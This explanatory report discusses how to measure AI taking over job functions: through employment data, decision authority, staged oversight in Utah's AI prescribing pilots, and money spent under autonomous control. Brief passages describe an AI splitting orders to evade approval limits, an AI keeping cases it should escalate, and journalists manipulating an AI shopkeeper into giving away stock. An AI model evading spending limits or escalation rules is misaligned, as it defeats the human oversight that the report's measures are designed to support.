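Whether output grows that much depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. If labour is the only cost, AI is free, and the firm passes on all its savings, the price falls to (1 − a) of its old level and sales rise by a factor of (1 − a)^(−e). Multiplying by the labour that each unit now needs gives

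New employment / old employment = (1 − a)^(1 − e).

With a = 0.6, employment falls by 37% if the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises by 20% if it is 1.2, as in the example. Real firms pay for AI and keep some of the savings, so the elasticity would have to be above 1 to hold employment steady.

Crane and Soto describe the same uncertainty for programming. AI lets each coder finish more work, which reduces employment if demand for software is inelastic and can raise it if demand is elastic. They think an increase is more likely over the long run, when businesses have had time to invent new products. Metaculus forecasters also cite this possibility as a reason to expect more developers.

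Crane and Soto's estimate shows how a rising headcount can hide a loss. Using the Current Population Survey, they tracked coders before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They also calculated how many coders there would have been if coders had kept a constant share of employment in every industry as those industries grew or shrank. This separates changes specific to coders from a slump in the technology sector, which would reduce all its jobs. Employment of coders kept growing after 2022, but by about 3% a year less than before once they controlled for industry. The estimate can't prove that AI was responsible, since anything else that hurt employment of coders in particular around the same date would produce the same result.

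Job losses can also overstate how much work AI has taken over. If the bookkeeping firm loses 30% of its clients, it may lay off 30 bookkeepers without using any AI.

Question writers can reduce both errors by including output in the question. In the example above, the number of bookkeepers per 1,000 invoices falls by 60%. This measure is close to the net task share with a fixed baseline and has the same weakness once the product changes. Official productivity statistics already divide output by hours for the whole economy. Metaculus' median forecasts are that output per hour will rise 27.5% by 2035 while total employment will fall by only 2.2%, though some of that productivity growth would have happened without AI.

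### What payroll and survey data have found so far

Two groups of researchers are now the standard references for opposite views on whether AI already affects employment, but they disagree less than the headlines suggest.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use monthly records from ADP, a large payroll company. They sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and compare employment in each group by age. The first version appeared in August 2025, and the current one follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month.

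Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three grew about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the others. In the data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew about 10%.

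The economists say they are describing a gap, not estimating what AI caused. Some evidence does point to AI, since the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for interest rates and remote work. It also appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

Education is the biggest reason to doubt that AI caused the fall in young workers' employment. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates halves the difference to about 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Young graduates may be having a hard time for reasons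 unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at the sort of knowledge people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging around the pandemic, before ChatGPT. The gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) traces the difference mostly to education, health care and public administration.

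Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measured how much the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. They reasoned that large-scale automation would leave fewer workers in the jobs most at risk, but they found broad stability, as they describe in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Their October 2025 report used a dissimilarity index and found the mix changing slightly faster than in the past, but the faster change began before AI was in wide use, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. By mid-2026 they still saw no link between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, though the changes since AI's launch were somewhat sharper than those after earlier technologies arrived.

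A dissimilarity index adds up the change in every occupation's share of total employment and halves the sum:

D = ½ (|s₁ − r₁| + |s₂ − r₂| + … + |sₙ − rₙ|)

Here rᵢ is occupation i's share of employment at the start and sᵢ its share now. The index is the proportion of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix. It is suited to measuring change across the whole labour market but is very insensitive to changes in one function. If every computer programmer in the country lost their job and all other occupations kept their relative sizes, the index would rise by only 0.29 percentage points, because programmers were 0.29% of employment. Metaculus' forecasters expect the occupational mix to change by 8.7% between November 2022 and 2027, so the complete disappearance of programmers would be hard to notice in the index.

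Friedman raises a different objection in *AI and Jobs*, that job categories can't capture changes in what people do within a job. A paralegal who now spends the day checking AI's drafts is still a paralegal in the data. This objection is correct and applies to any headcount, including the one in the payroll study.

The two sets of findings are consistent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no widespread displacement. Total employment in their sample rose about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a sizeable shortfall among them has little effect on the total. Neither study supports a claim that AI has taken over an occupation. The payroll study gives some support to the narrower claim that employers in exposed occupations now hire fewer beginners,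 though AI is a plausible but unproven reason.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

A more direct approach to attribution is to count the layoffs that companies publicly attribute to AI. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a total of 214,218 from 2023 to November 2026, as counted by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. Without November, that total is about 193,000, some 15,000 fewer than Goldman's, although both counts rest on companies' public statements.

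Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI swing too much to measure how much work is passing to it. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. In November they blamed it for 20,992, or 28% of the 75,321 cuts reported for the month in *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). The swings come from when a handful of large companies announce restructuring plans, not from changes in AI's abilities. Some of those plans run for years, such as Procter & Gamble's, which intends to cut 20% to 30% of its product supply staff through automation by 2030.

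Critics say companies also use AI as an excuse, which some call "AI washing". A chief executive who overhired, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient. One forecaster quoted by Metaculus is "quite skeptical" that AI was the immediate cause of most of the job losses blamed on it. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, says more mildly in Lichtenberg's article that, whether or not AI is replacing particular jobs, the money for them is going to AI. A company that lays off staff to pay for data centres can truthfully name AI as the reason, even if no AI does the work those people did.

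Employers may also leave AI out of the reasons they give for job cuts. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 while pushing to adopt AI, but said it wanted less bureaucracy. Nobody outside the company can say how many of those jobs were lost to AI.

More important, the Goldman and Challenger counts leave out every job that disappears without a layoff, as when a company stops replacing people who leave or never advertises a post. Yet in the ADP data, employment of young workers has fallen behind mainly in this way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers have become less likely to leave or lose a job since 2022, and that the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the others they compared, so the gap in employment came from hiring. Using a model meant to include such effects, Goldman put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month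 in affected industries as of June 2026, roughly double the average monthly count of layoffs.

AI also creates jobs, which makes total employment harder to interpret. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend. Those jobs last only until the buildings are finished, but for now they raise total employment whether or not AI has taken over a function.

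An employer's statement would be better evidence if it were specific. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast argue that a layoff plan attributed to AI must name the work that AI changes. If a company said it was cutting 40 clerks because AI would process its routine invoices, an observer could check a year later whether the company had hired other clerks or sent the invoices to a contractor.

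## Asking who has the authority to decide

In ordinary speech, the person who runs a department makes its decisions. A manager runs an accounts office even if her clerks process all the invoices. By that standard, AI runs a function once it has decision authority and can act without a person's prior approval. If a supervisor must approve every refund before the money goes out, the company has not handed refunds over to AI, even if AI does all the preparation.

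While AI needs a supervisor's approval, the refund desk can issue refunds only as fast as she approves them, and it stops when she goes home. She can also catch a mistake before it reaches a customer. Removing the approval step speeds up the desk but loses that protection, so customers and regulators have good reason to care more about this change than about the clerks' hours.

Outside events affect decision authority less than they affect headcount. A recession, for example, can reduce headcount without changing who may approve a refund. Companies also tend to record who has authority in their software's permissions, in a policy or, in licensed professions, in an agreement with a regulator. An auditor can check whether, on a given date, the software can send a refund that nobody has approved, but will find it much harder to check whether a supervisor really reviews refunds before approving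 them.

### Formal and effective authority

Suppose AI proposes an answer to each of 1,000 refund requests, and a supervisor changes 3 of the answers and then signs them all. She had the final say every time, so by this measure AI made none of the decisions. But 99.7% of the customers got the answer that AI proposed.

Economists had a theory of this gap long before anyone applied it to software. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real or effective authority, which is control over what actually happens. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, she accepts his proposal, because a project she picked blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate's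 judgement therefore prevails with probability

(1 − E) × e

where E is the probability that the boss learns enough to judge for herself and e is the probability that the subordinate does. If AI always has a proposal (e = 1) and the supervisor studies one refund in ten (E = 0.1), AI has effective authority over 90% of refunds, although she signs all of them.

The model doesn't fit AI perfectly, because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has interests of his own, such as his career, and the boss accepts his proposals only because those interests don't conflict too much with hers. But the point about information still applies. They also describe conditions that give subordinates more effective authority without any change in the formal rules, including overloaded bosses and urgent decisions. For example, company directors who first see the annual report when it is ready usually have to approve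 it for lack of time. AI makes overload more likely, because it can produce proposals much faster than anyone can study them.

Medicine has a real case like the refund example. Doctronic, a health technology company, has an AI system that renews existing prescriptions in Utah. The company said the system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). About three months into the pilot, a medical practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The AI therefore had no formal authority over renewals, although if the company's figure is right, practitioners would rarely have decided differently.

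You can't tell how much authority a supervisor has kept from the number of changes she makes. At one company, AI gets 3 refunds in 1,000 wrong, and the supervisor studies every case and corrects all 3. At another, AI gets 30 in 1,000 wrong, and the supervisor studies one case in ten and corrects 3. Both companies report that people changed 0.3% of AI's proposals. The first supervisor is in control and usually agrees with AI, while the second has approved 27 wrong refunds. An auditor could tell them apart by mixing 50 deliberately wrong proposals into the queue. The first supervisor should catch all 50, and the second about 5.

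Even an accurate figure of 99.7% can overstate AI's influence. If company policy is to refund any unopened item returned within 30 days, a clerk would have given nearly all the same answers as the AI, and the managers who wrote the policy made the decision that matters. An organisation can let AI make thousands of small decisions while people keep the few large ones. OpenAI, for example, says that people still set its research priorities.

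### Scales that a question could borrow

Engineers have graded the division of control between people and machines for decades. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, finds that organisations still lack a common vocabulary for AI agents. The best-known scale, described by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, has ten levels. At level 3, as VentureBeat quotes it, the computer "narrows the selection down to a few" options. At level 4 it recommends one, and at level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At higher levels the computer acts first and reports less and less, until at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

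Level 5 is the last level that requires prior approval, so decisions that people can only veto are hard to classify. Suppose a refund goes out after ten minutes unless an employee objects. If nobody objects, AI made the decision, because nobody approved it, but the company could argue that silence was consent. Whoever writes the question can settle this in advance by counting a refund as approved only if the software's log shows that an employee opened the case before the money went out.

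SAE International, an engineering body, publishes a similar six-level scale for driving. The software vendor Pickaxe summarises it as running from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car drives anywhere with nobody watching. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car prompts them to. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over, but the car drives itself only in certain places or conditions. Level 4 is a useful model for job functions because AI can have complete authority within limits. For example, a company might let AI decide every refund for US customers on orders less than a month old, or every refund up to a set amount, just as companies cap what AI agents may spend.

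*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work, an approver hears from the agent mainly when it is stuck or about to do something risky, and an observer can only watch and stop it. The paper treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's ability. A company may require a person's approval even though its AI makes fewer mistakes than she does, or let a poor system act alone, so the grade describes how the company uses AI and is no evidence of how good the AI is.

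These scales grade one system doing one activity, but a function contains many activities. On a support desk, AI might answer delivery questions alone, propose refunds for approval and take no part in legal complaints, so no single level describes the desk. An alternative is to ask what share of the desk's decisions are at level 6 or above on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, though that share needs weights, as task share does.

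### What European law counts as an automated decision

Lawmakers have also had to define when a machine has made a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but it must provide safeguards. If the company relies on a contract or consent, these safeguards must include the right to have a person intervene.

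The EU's highest court has limited companies' ability to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign off. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

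In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's calculation of a consumer's score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when the score from the agency, SCHUFA, was too low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's final answer counted, companies could get around the law by treating the score as mere preparation. They added that the applicant could not get an explanation either, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the bank generally would not have one.

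Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, since staff nearly always followed the score. But the judges placed the decision earlier, when the software produced the score, and did not examine how carefully bank staff reviewed applications.

A forecasting question could use the same idea and count a decision as the AI's if people follow its output in almost all cases. The 1,000 refunds would qualify. The question's writer would need to put a number on "almost all", because the judgment gives none. The writer should also count refusals and approvals separately, because the German court's finding concerned low scores. A bank that always refuses applicants with low scores may still have staff who carefully consider applicants with high scores.

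Article 22 is too narrow to be the whole test. It protects individuals from significant decisions, so it would leave out most small refunds and every invoice that AI files under the right account. It also covers any automated processing, including simple rules. The regulation dates from 2016 and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so ordinary software could hold decision authority well before today's AI. A question about AI therefore has to define which software counts.

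### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah's regulators have set out the steps by which an AI system can gain authority. The state's Office of AI Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatment to adults without an existing prescription. A patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. The AI chooses from a list of approved creams and gels, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne.

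The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of oversight. In the first, two physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the AI issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them afterwards each week. In the third, physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10%, as well as every case with a reported side effect or a clinical disagreement. To advance from the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a case it should have refused to handle. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) adds that the first stage covers 100 patients and the second up to 500, and that the state must approve each move to a new stage in writing.

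ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving prescriptions at first, daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. Accounts of the pilot differ, so the signed agreement, which the state publishes, should settle any forecasting question about it.

When AI starts to "prescribe" depends on the test. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported on October 6 that AI was already prescribing for some patients, but physicians still had to approve every prescription then. Nolla says the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The AI therefore could not have issued a prescription without prior approval before November 2, and sampling cannot begin before December 28. Every prescription goes out under a human physician's licence, so AI will never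 prescribe in this pilot if the test is whose name is on the prescription. If the test is whose judgement prevails, AI may have been prescribing from the first day, since the company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases.

The 95% threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because if physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Utah has set a stricter rule for Legion Health, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Rules can also change during a pilot. Doctronic's system could originally move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 within each group of medicines. For a question that asked only whether Doctronic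 would "reach phase two", this change would have made a "yes" less likely partway through the pilot.

Utah officials and their critics both treat the important distinction as whether a physician must approve each prescription renewal beforehand. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects to the later stage, when review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Aghion and Tirole's argument gives a reason to worry earlier. A physician who approves hundreds of nearly identical renewals may stop studying them while approval is still compulsory,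 and the state would record those approvals as a high rate of agreement with the AI.

Utah can only waive its own rules. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asks whether federal law allows software to prescribe at all and whether Nolla's system needs approval as a medical device. If the answers go against the company, the AI could lose its authority even if it has made no mistakes.

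### The last person in the process

A test that requires AI to do everything may never be met, even when AI does almost everything. In one thought experiment, Hilda is the last person involved in making films, and AI does the rest. She is unusually good at small changes to scripts and costs very little compared with the film, so the studio has no reason to let her go. The answer to when films will be "100% automated" then depends on whether Hilda keeps her job, and forecasters learn almost nothing about AI from it.

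Suppose AI makes a million decisions a year at a support desk, and the company keeps one employee at $60,000 to handle the strangest complaints. She costs 6 cents per decision, and if she prevents one $100,000 mistake each year, she saves the company more than her salary. Companies may also keep a person for legal reasons. A firm might need a human chief executive on paper long after AI had taken over most of the job.

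Measuring decision authority works well if Hilda handles only the exceptions, because AI would still make more than 99% of decisions without approval. It works badly if the law requires her to sign everything. The share of decisions that AI makes alone is then zero, even though Hilda works 2,000 hours a year, which leaves about seven seconds for each of the million decisions. She can therefore have very little effective authority despite having all of the formal authority.

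Driverless taxis are an example of the last-human problem. Nobody sits at the wheel, but the companies employ remote staff who help when a car is stuck. Cars run by Cruise, a company that has since closed, needed help every few miles. A passenger would call such a car driverless, but it isn't "fully automated" in the strict sense.

Better software reduces how much help the cars need, but people still have to be available to give it. If a fleet drives a million miles a week, a car needs help every 5 miles, and each request takes 30 seconds, the staff spend about 1,670 hours a week on requests, or roughly 42 full-time jobs. If the cars need help a hundredth as often, the work falls to about 17 hours a week. But somebody has to be on duty for all 168 hours of the week, which takes at least five people working 40 hours each. The company would still employ those five even if the cars needed help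 only once a month.

The remote staff's tasks matter more than their existence. SAE's standard distinguishes remote assistance, where a person gives the car information or advice, from remote driving, where a person steers it. If an employee tells the car that a blocked lane has reopened and the car chooses its own path, the software still has authority over the driving. A question could allow unlimited remote advice, count remote driving as human control and set a maximum number of interventions per thousand miles.

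Another way to decide who is in charge is to check who is legally responsible. According to interface, a European think tank, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. Utah keeps a licensed physician responsible even when the AI issues a prescription alone. Legal responsibility is easy to look up, but lawmakers decide who holds it, so a change in the law could make AI appear to take over a function when nothing in the work had changed.

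### Quantities to measure and who could publish them

Most of the disagreement about authority comes from trying to measure it with one number. Four quantities would give a much clearer picture, and a company could calculate all of them from its software's logs.

| Quantity | Calculation | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share decided without prior approval | Decisions that took effect before a person approved them ÷ all decisions | Splitting one decision into many small ones |
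| Override rate | Decisions that a person changed or reversed ÷ decisions that a person reviewed | Reviewers who don't look closely |
| Escalation rate | Cases that AI passed to a person ÷ all cases that AI received | AI that keeps cases it should pass on |
| Review time | Median time a person spent on each reviewed decision | Cases left open on a screen |

The figures are most useful together. An override rate of 0.3% may not mean that the supervisor agrees with the AI if the supervisor signed 1,000 refunds in 50 minutes, or one every three seconds. A falling escalation rate could mean that the AI has become better at hard cases or that it has started to decide cases it should escalate. Complaints and later reversals help to show which.

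Sampling makes the override rate less reliable. Suppose an AI system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, 1% of them are wrong, and physicians check 100 chosen at random. The sample would contain no errors in about 37% of months (0.99¹⁰⁰), so a question should use results pooled over a longer period.

A disagreement rate also needs a baseline. If two physicians who see the same patients disagree on 6% of them, an AI system that disagrees with a physician on 5% does so no more often than another physician would. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* tells companies to measure how often human reviewers disagree with one another and to publish that rate beside the AI's. Companies should also publish the pilot's current phase, the dates it advanced and the results that allowed it to advance. The state receives escalation rates in separate reports, checks key figures itself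 and writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases.

Few functions have a regulator that collects this much information. For an ordinary support desk, the company and its software supplier hold the logs, as they do for task share. They may want AI to look more independent than it is, or less independent if the law restricts automated decisions. European companies have to tell people when they make automated decisions covered by Article 22, so a privacy notice could help show whether a company makes such decisions, but not what share of its decisions they are.

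Outsiders would therefore need the same kind of audit as for task share. The criteria might require that AI decide at least 90% of refund requests without prior approval over three months, and that people later reverse no more than 2% of the decisions in a random sample. Reviewers would judge each case in the sample before seeing the AI's decision.

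## Tracing the money that AI controls

A company could measure how far it has handed its refund desk over to AI by adding up the money that AI refunds without a person's prior approval. This measure, spend under autonomous control, has a practical advantage over the others because accountants already record every payment, auditors check the records, and the bank keeps its own copy. The company doesn't have to estimate how long an invoice takes to process or decide who counts as a programmer.

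Measuring money also weights decisions by their importance. If AI approves 10,000 refunds of $5 while a manager signs one contract for $2 million, AI has made nearly all the decisions but controls only 2.4% of the money.

The best argument for this measure is that a company that lets AI spend $1 million unsupervised will lose money if the AI spends it badly, whereas anyone can announce that AI runs a department. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. If a company raises an AI system's budget after seeing what can go wrong, that is better evidence of trust than a press release.

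However, payment records show the amount, date and payee, but often don't show who chose to pay. An auditor can confirm that $4,000 went to a supplier without learning whether AI or a clerk picked that supplier. To find out, the auditor needs the approval logs, which are as private as the logs used for the other measures. Spending is also a poor measure for functions that involve little money. For example, AI could write all of a company's software without buying anything.

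### Three sums that people call "AI spending"

Suppose an insurer pays $40,000 a month for AI software to run its claims department. The AI orders $15,000 of hire cars and replacement locks for customers without human approval. It also decides claims worth $2 million, but a person approves $1.4 million of that before payment.

Spending under autonomous control totals $615,000, which is the $15,000 of orders plus the $600,000 of claims that nobody approved. A reporter could also call the $40,000 or the $2 million "AI spending".

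Money spent on AI is the easiest of these sums to find. Hill's *What Link data tells us about AI spending* analyses how much customers of Link, a digital wallet owned by the payments company Stripe, pay for AI products. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that spending on supply chain software with agentic AI will grow from under $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion in 2030. The AI bills of OpenAI's researchers are another example. None of these figures measures how much money AI controls, because a company can spend heavily on chatbots that never buy anything, or pay a small subscription for software that manages a large budget.

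The value of the transactions that AI decides can be far larger than the amount at risk. A lender expects to get most of its loans back, and a trading program that buys and sells the same $1 million of shares 50 times in a day has bought $50 million of shares without risking more than about $1 million. This value also depends on how the resolver treats refusals. If AI turns down $5 million of claims, it has paid out nothing but has still made decisions that matter a great deal to the customers, so a question about claims should use the amount customers claimed.

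### How an approval limit changes the share

To compare organisations of different sizes, a question writer can turn the sum into a percentage:

Autonomous share = money committed without a person's prior approval / all money committed in the function

Companies often let software make small payments but require a person to approve payments above a limit. Suppose a department makes 1,000 payments a month, totaling $750,000, and the company lets AI make every payment below the limit on its own. Of the 1,000, 900 are under $500 and average $100, 80 are between $500 and $5,000 and average $2,000, and 20 are larger and average $25,000.

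| AI may pay without approval | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Under $500 | 90% | 12% |
| Under $5,000 | 98% | 33% |
| Any amount | 100% | 100% |

With the $500 limit, AI settles nine payments in ten but people control 88% of the money, so the company and a critic can each cite a true figure. The share by value may stay low for years after AI has taken over most of the work, then jump when the company lets AI settle the last 20 payments. One unusual purchase can also change the share. If the department buys a building for $750,000 and a person signs, AI's share falls from 12% to 6%, although AI is doing the same work as before.

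The gap is smaller where payments are more similar in size. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports the sizes of orders placed by AI shopping agents at online stores that use the company's fraud checks. About 90% are under $500, 6% are between $500 and $1,000, and 4% are over $1,000. The average was $237 over the three months to late November. Orders over $500 make up at least about 30% of the value, because even at the bottom of their ranges they would account for $70 of the $237 average (0.06 × $500 + 0.04 × $1,000). A $500 limit would cover nine orders in ten but at most about 70% of the money.

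An AI system could get around a limit by splitting a $2,000 order into five orders of $400. Stripe's wallet for AI agents has separate limits for each transaction, each day and each 30 days. A forecasting question could count all payments to one supplier in a month as one payment.

### Advertising, trading and lending

AI already controls more money in online advertising than in any other area outsiders can see. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Aims To Fully Automate Advertising With AI By 2026* (2025) recounts a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wanted brands to be able to create and target adverts entirely with its AI by the end of 2026. The headline is stronger than the report, because offering brands full automation is different from automating all advertising.

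Meta has largely done the first. An advertiser using its Advantage+ system supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some material, and the software decides who sees which advert, where and at what price (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*). In April 2026, EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers* described the system as available for fully automated, end-to-end use. In June, Meta announced a wider set of tools that need only context and guidance from the advertiser (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*).

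Meta has not done the second. *Meta offers creative targeting for ads* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that in October 2026 Meta was still testing features for its AI tools, and that it added a way for other companies' software to set age ranges and genders for parts of a campaign. Some advertisers evidently still want to choose their audience.

Meta (2025) told investors that advertisers were spending at a rate of more than $60 billion a year through its "completely end-to-end AI-powered ad tools". EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports advertising revenue of $63.06 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 26% from a year earlier. That implies about $50 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or $200 billion at an annual rate, so roughly 30% of Meta's advertising revenue was passing through the automated tools in late 2025.

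Whether all of this counts as autonomous spending depends on what a person has to approve. If a shoe shop gives Advantage+ a budget of $10,000, its owner has approved the total but none of the purchases. If approving the total meant making the purchases, a finance director who sets a department's budget would make all its purchases, which isn't how people talk. The better definition therefore counts spending as autonomous when no person approves the individual purchases, but the question has to state this. Advertising also has an unusual conflict of interest, because Meta's software spends the shop's money on Meta's own product.

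In share trading, an investment manager may decide to buy a million shares and leave software to split the purchase into thousands of small orders over the day. A measure of the money AI controls would need to separate the investment decision from its execution, and regulators in the European Union already collect this information. Investment firms must identify in their transaction reports who made the decision and, separately, who executed it, and each can be a person or an algorithm. The reports are not public, though, and "algorithm" includes simple rules that few people would call AI.

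Lenders can measure automation from application to payment. Upstart, a US lending platform, reports that a little over 90% of its loans in 2025 went through with no human involvement on its part. That is a share of loans, not dollars, so staff could still be handling the largest ones. A measure can also understate the software's role. In the SCHUFA case, bank staff made the final decisions, so a strict test of prior approval would have attributed none of the refusals to the software.

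### Agents that shop

Consumers can now send AI agents to buy things, but the amounts are still tiny. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. That is about 0.05% of Stripe's total payments over the same period a year earlier, which were $40 billion.

Even that small figure may overstate the money under autonomous control. Stripe's developer guide *Enable agents to spend* describes a process in which an agent requests a payment, stating the amount and seller, and can pay only after the customer approves. The customer has 30 minutes to respond and must approve again if the price rises. If all $20 million went through this process, AI placed the orders but committed no money without approval. Hill writes in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Stripe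 plans to let people choose when an agent can act alone. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa's payment feature for ChatGPT also has spending limits and required approval steps.

Customers may approve an AI agent's purchase requests without reading them, which would give the agent effective authority over the purchase. Users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Techlicious. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether users were careless or the requests were good.

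Growth figures are much less informative than dollar amounts. Forter counted 197 times as many orders from agents over the 2026 shopping weekend as in the previous year's peak season, while Shopify, which hosts online stores, reported that agents were selling 3.3 times as much as on the last Black Friday. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* that nobody had put a dollar figure on this kind of shopping. A forecast that agent sales will "grow tenfold" would be right on Forter's network and wrong on Shopify's, and neither result would show whether agents matter to retailers.

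Forter separates three categories that other holiday reports combine. AI-referred shoppers click through from a chatbot and buy for themselves, AI-influenced sales involve AI in any way, and agentic orders are those the agent placed. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions, so the choice of category can greatly change the estimate of how much spending AI controls.

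### Paying for each resolved case

Some firms that sell AI for customer support now charge for each case it resolves. This gives outsiders an unusual count of AI's completed work, one that both buyer and seller have accepted. The seller benefits from a high count, but the buyer pays for each case and so has a reason to keep the count low. Intercom's executives say in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that customers can review what the AI resolved and check its value themselves. An invoice is therefore better evidence than an advertised figure.

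The two sides still have to define "resolved". Intercom charges $0.99 per "outcome" for Fin, its AI support agent. A case counts if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, which Intercom assumes after 24 hours of silence. A case therefore counts as resolved even if the customer gave up without saying so. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, but if the customer phones instead, the case may still count as resolved.

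Since late 2025, Intercom has also charged when Fin completes a set procedure that ends by handing the case to a person. *Resolution-based pricing, explained*, by Intercom's competitor My AskAI, describes this change, and Intercom's own pricing page confirms the rule. Intercom leaves these handoffs out of Fin's published resolution rate, so the rate no longer matches what Intercom bills for.

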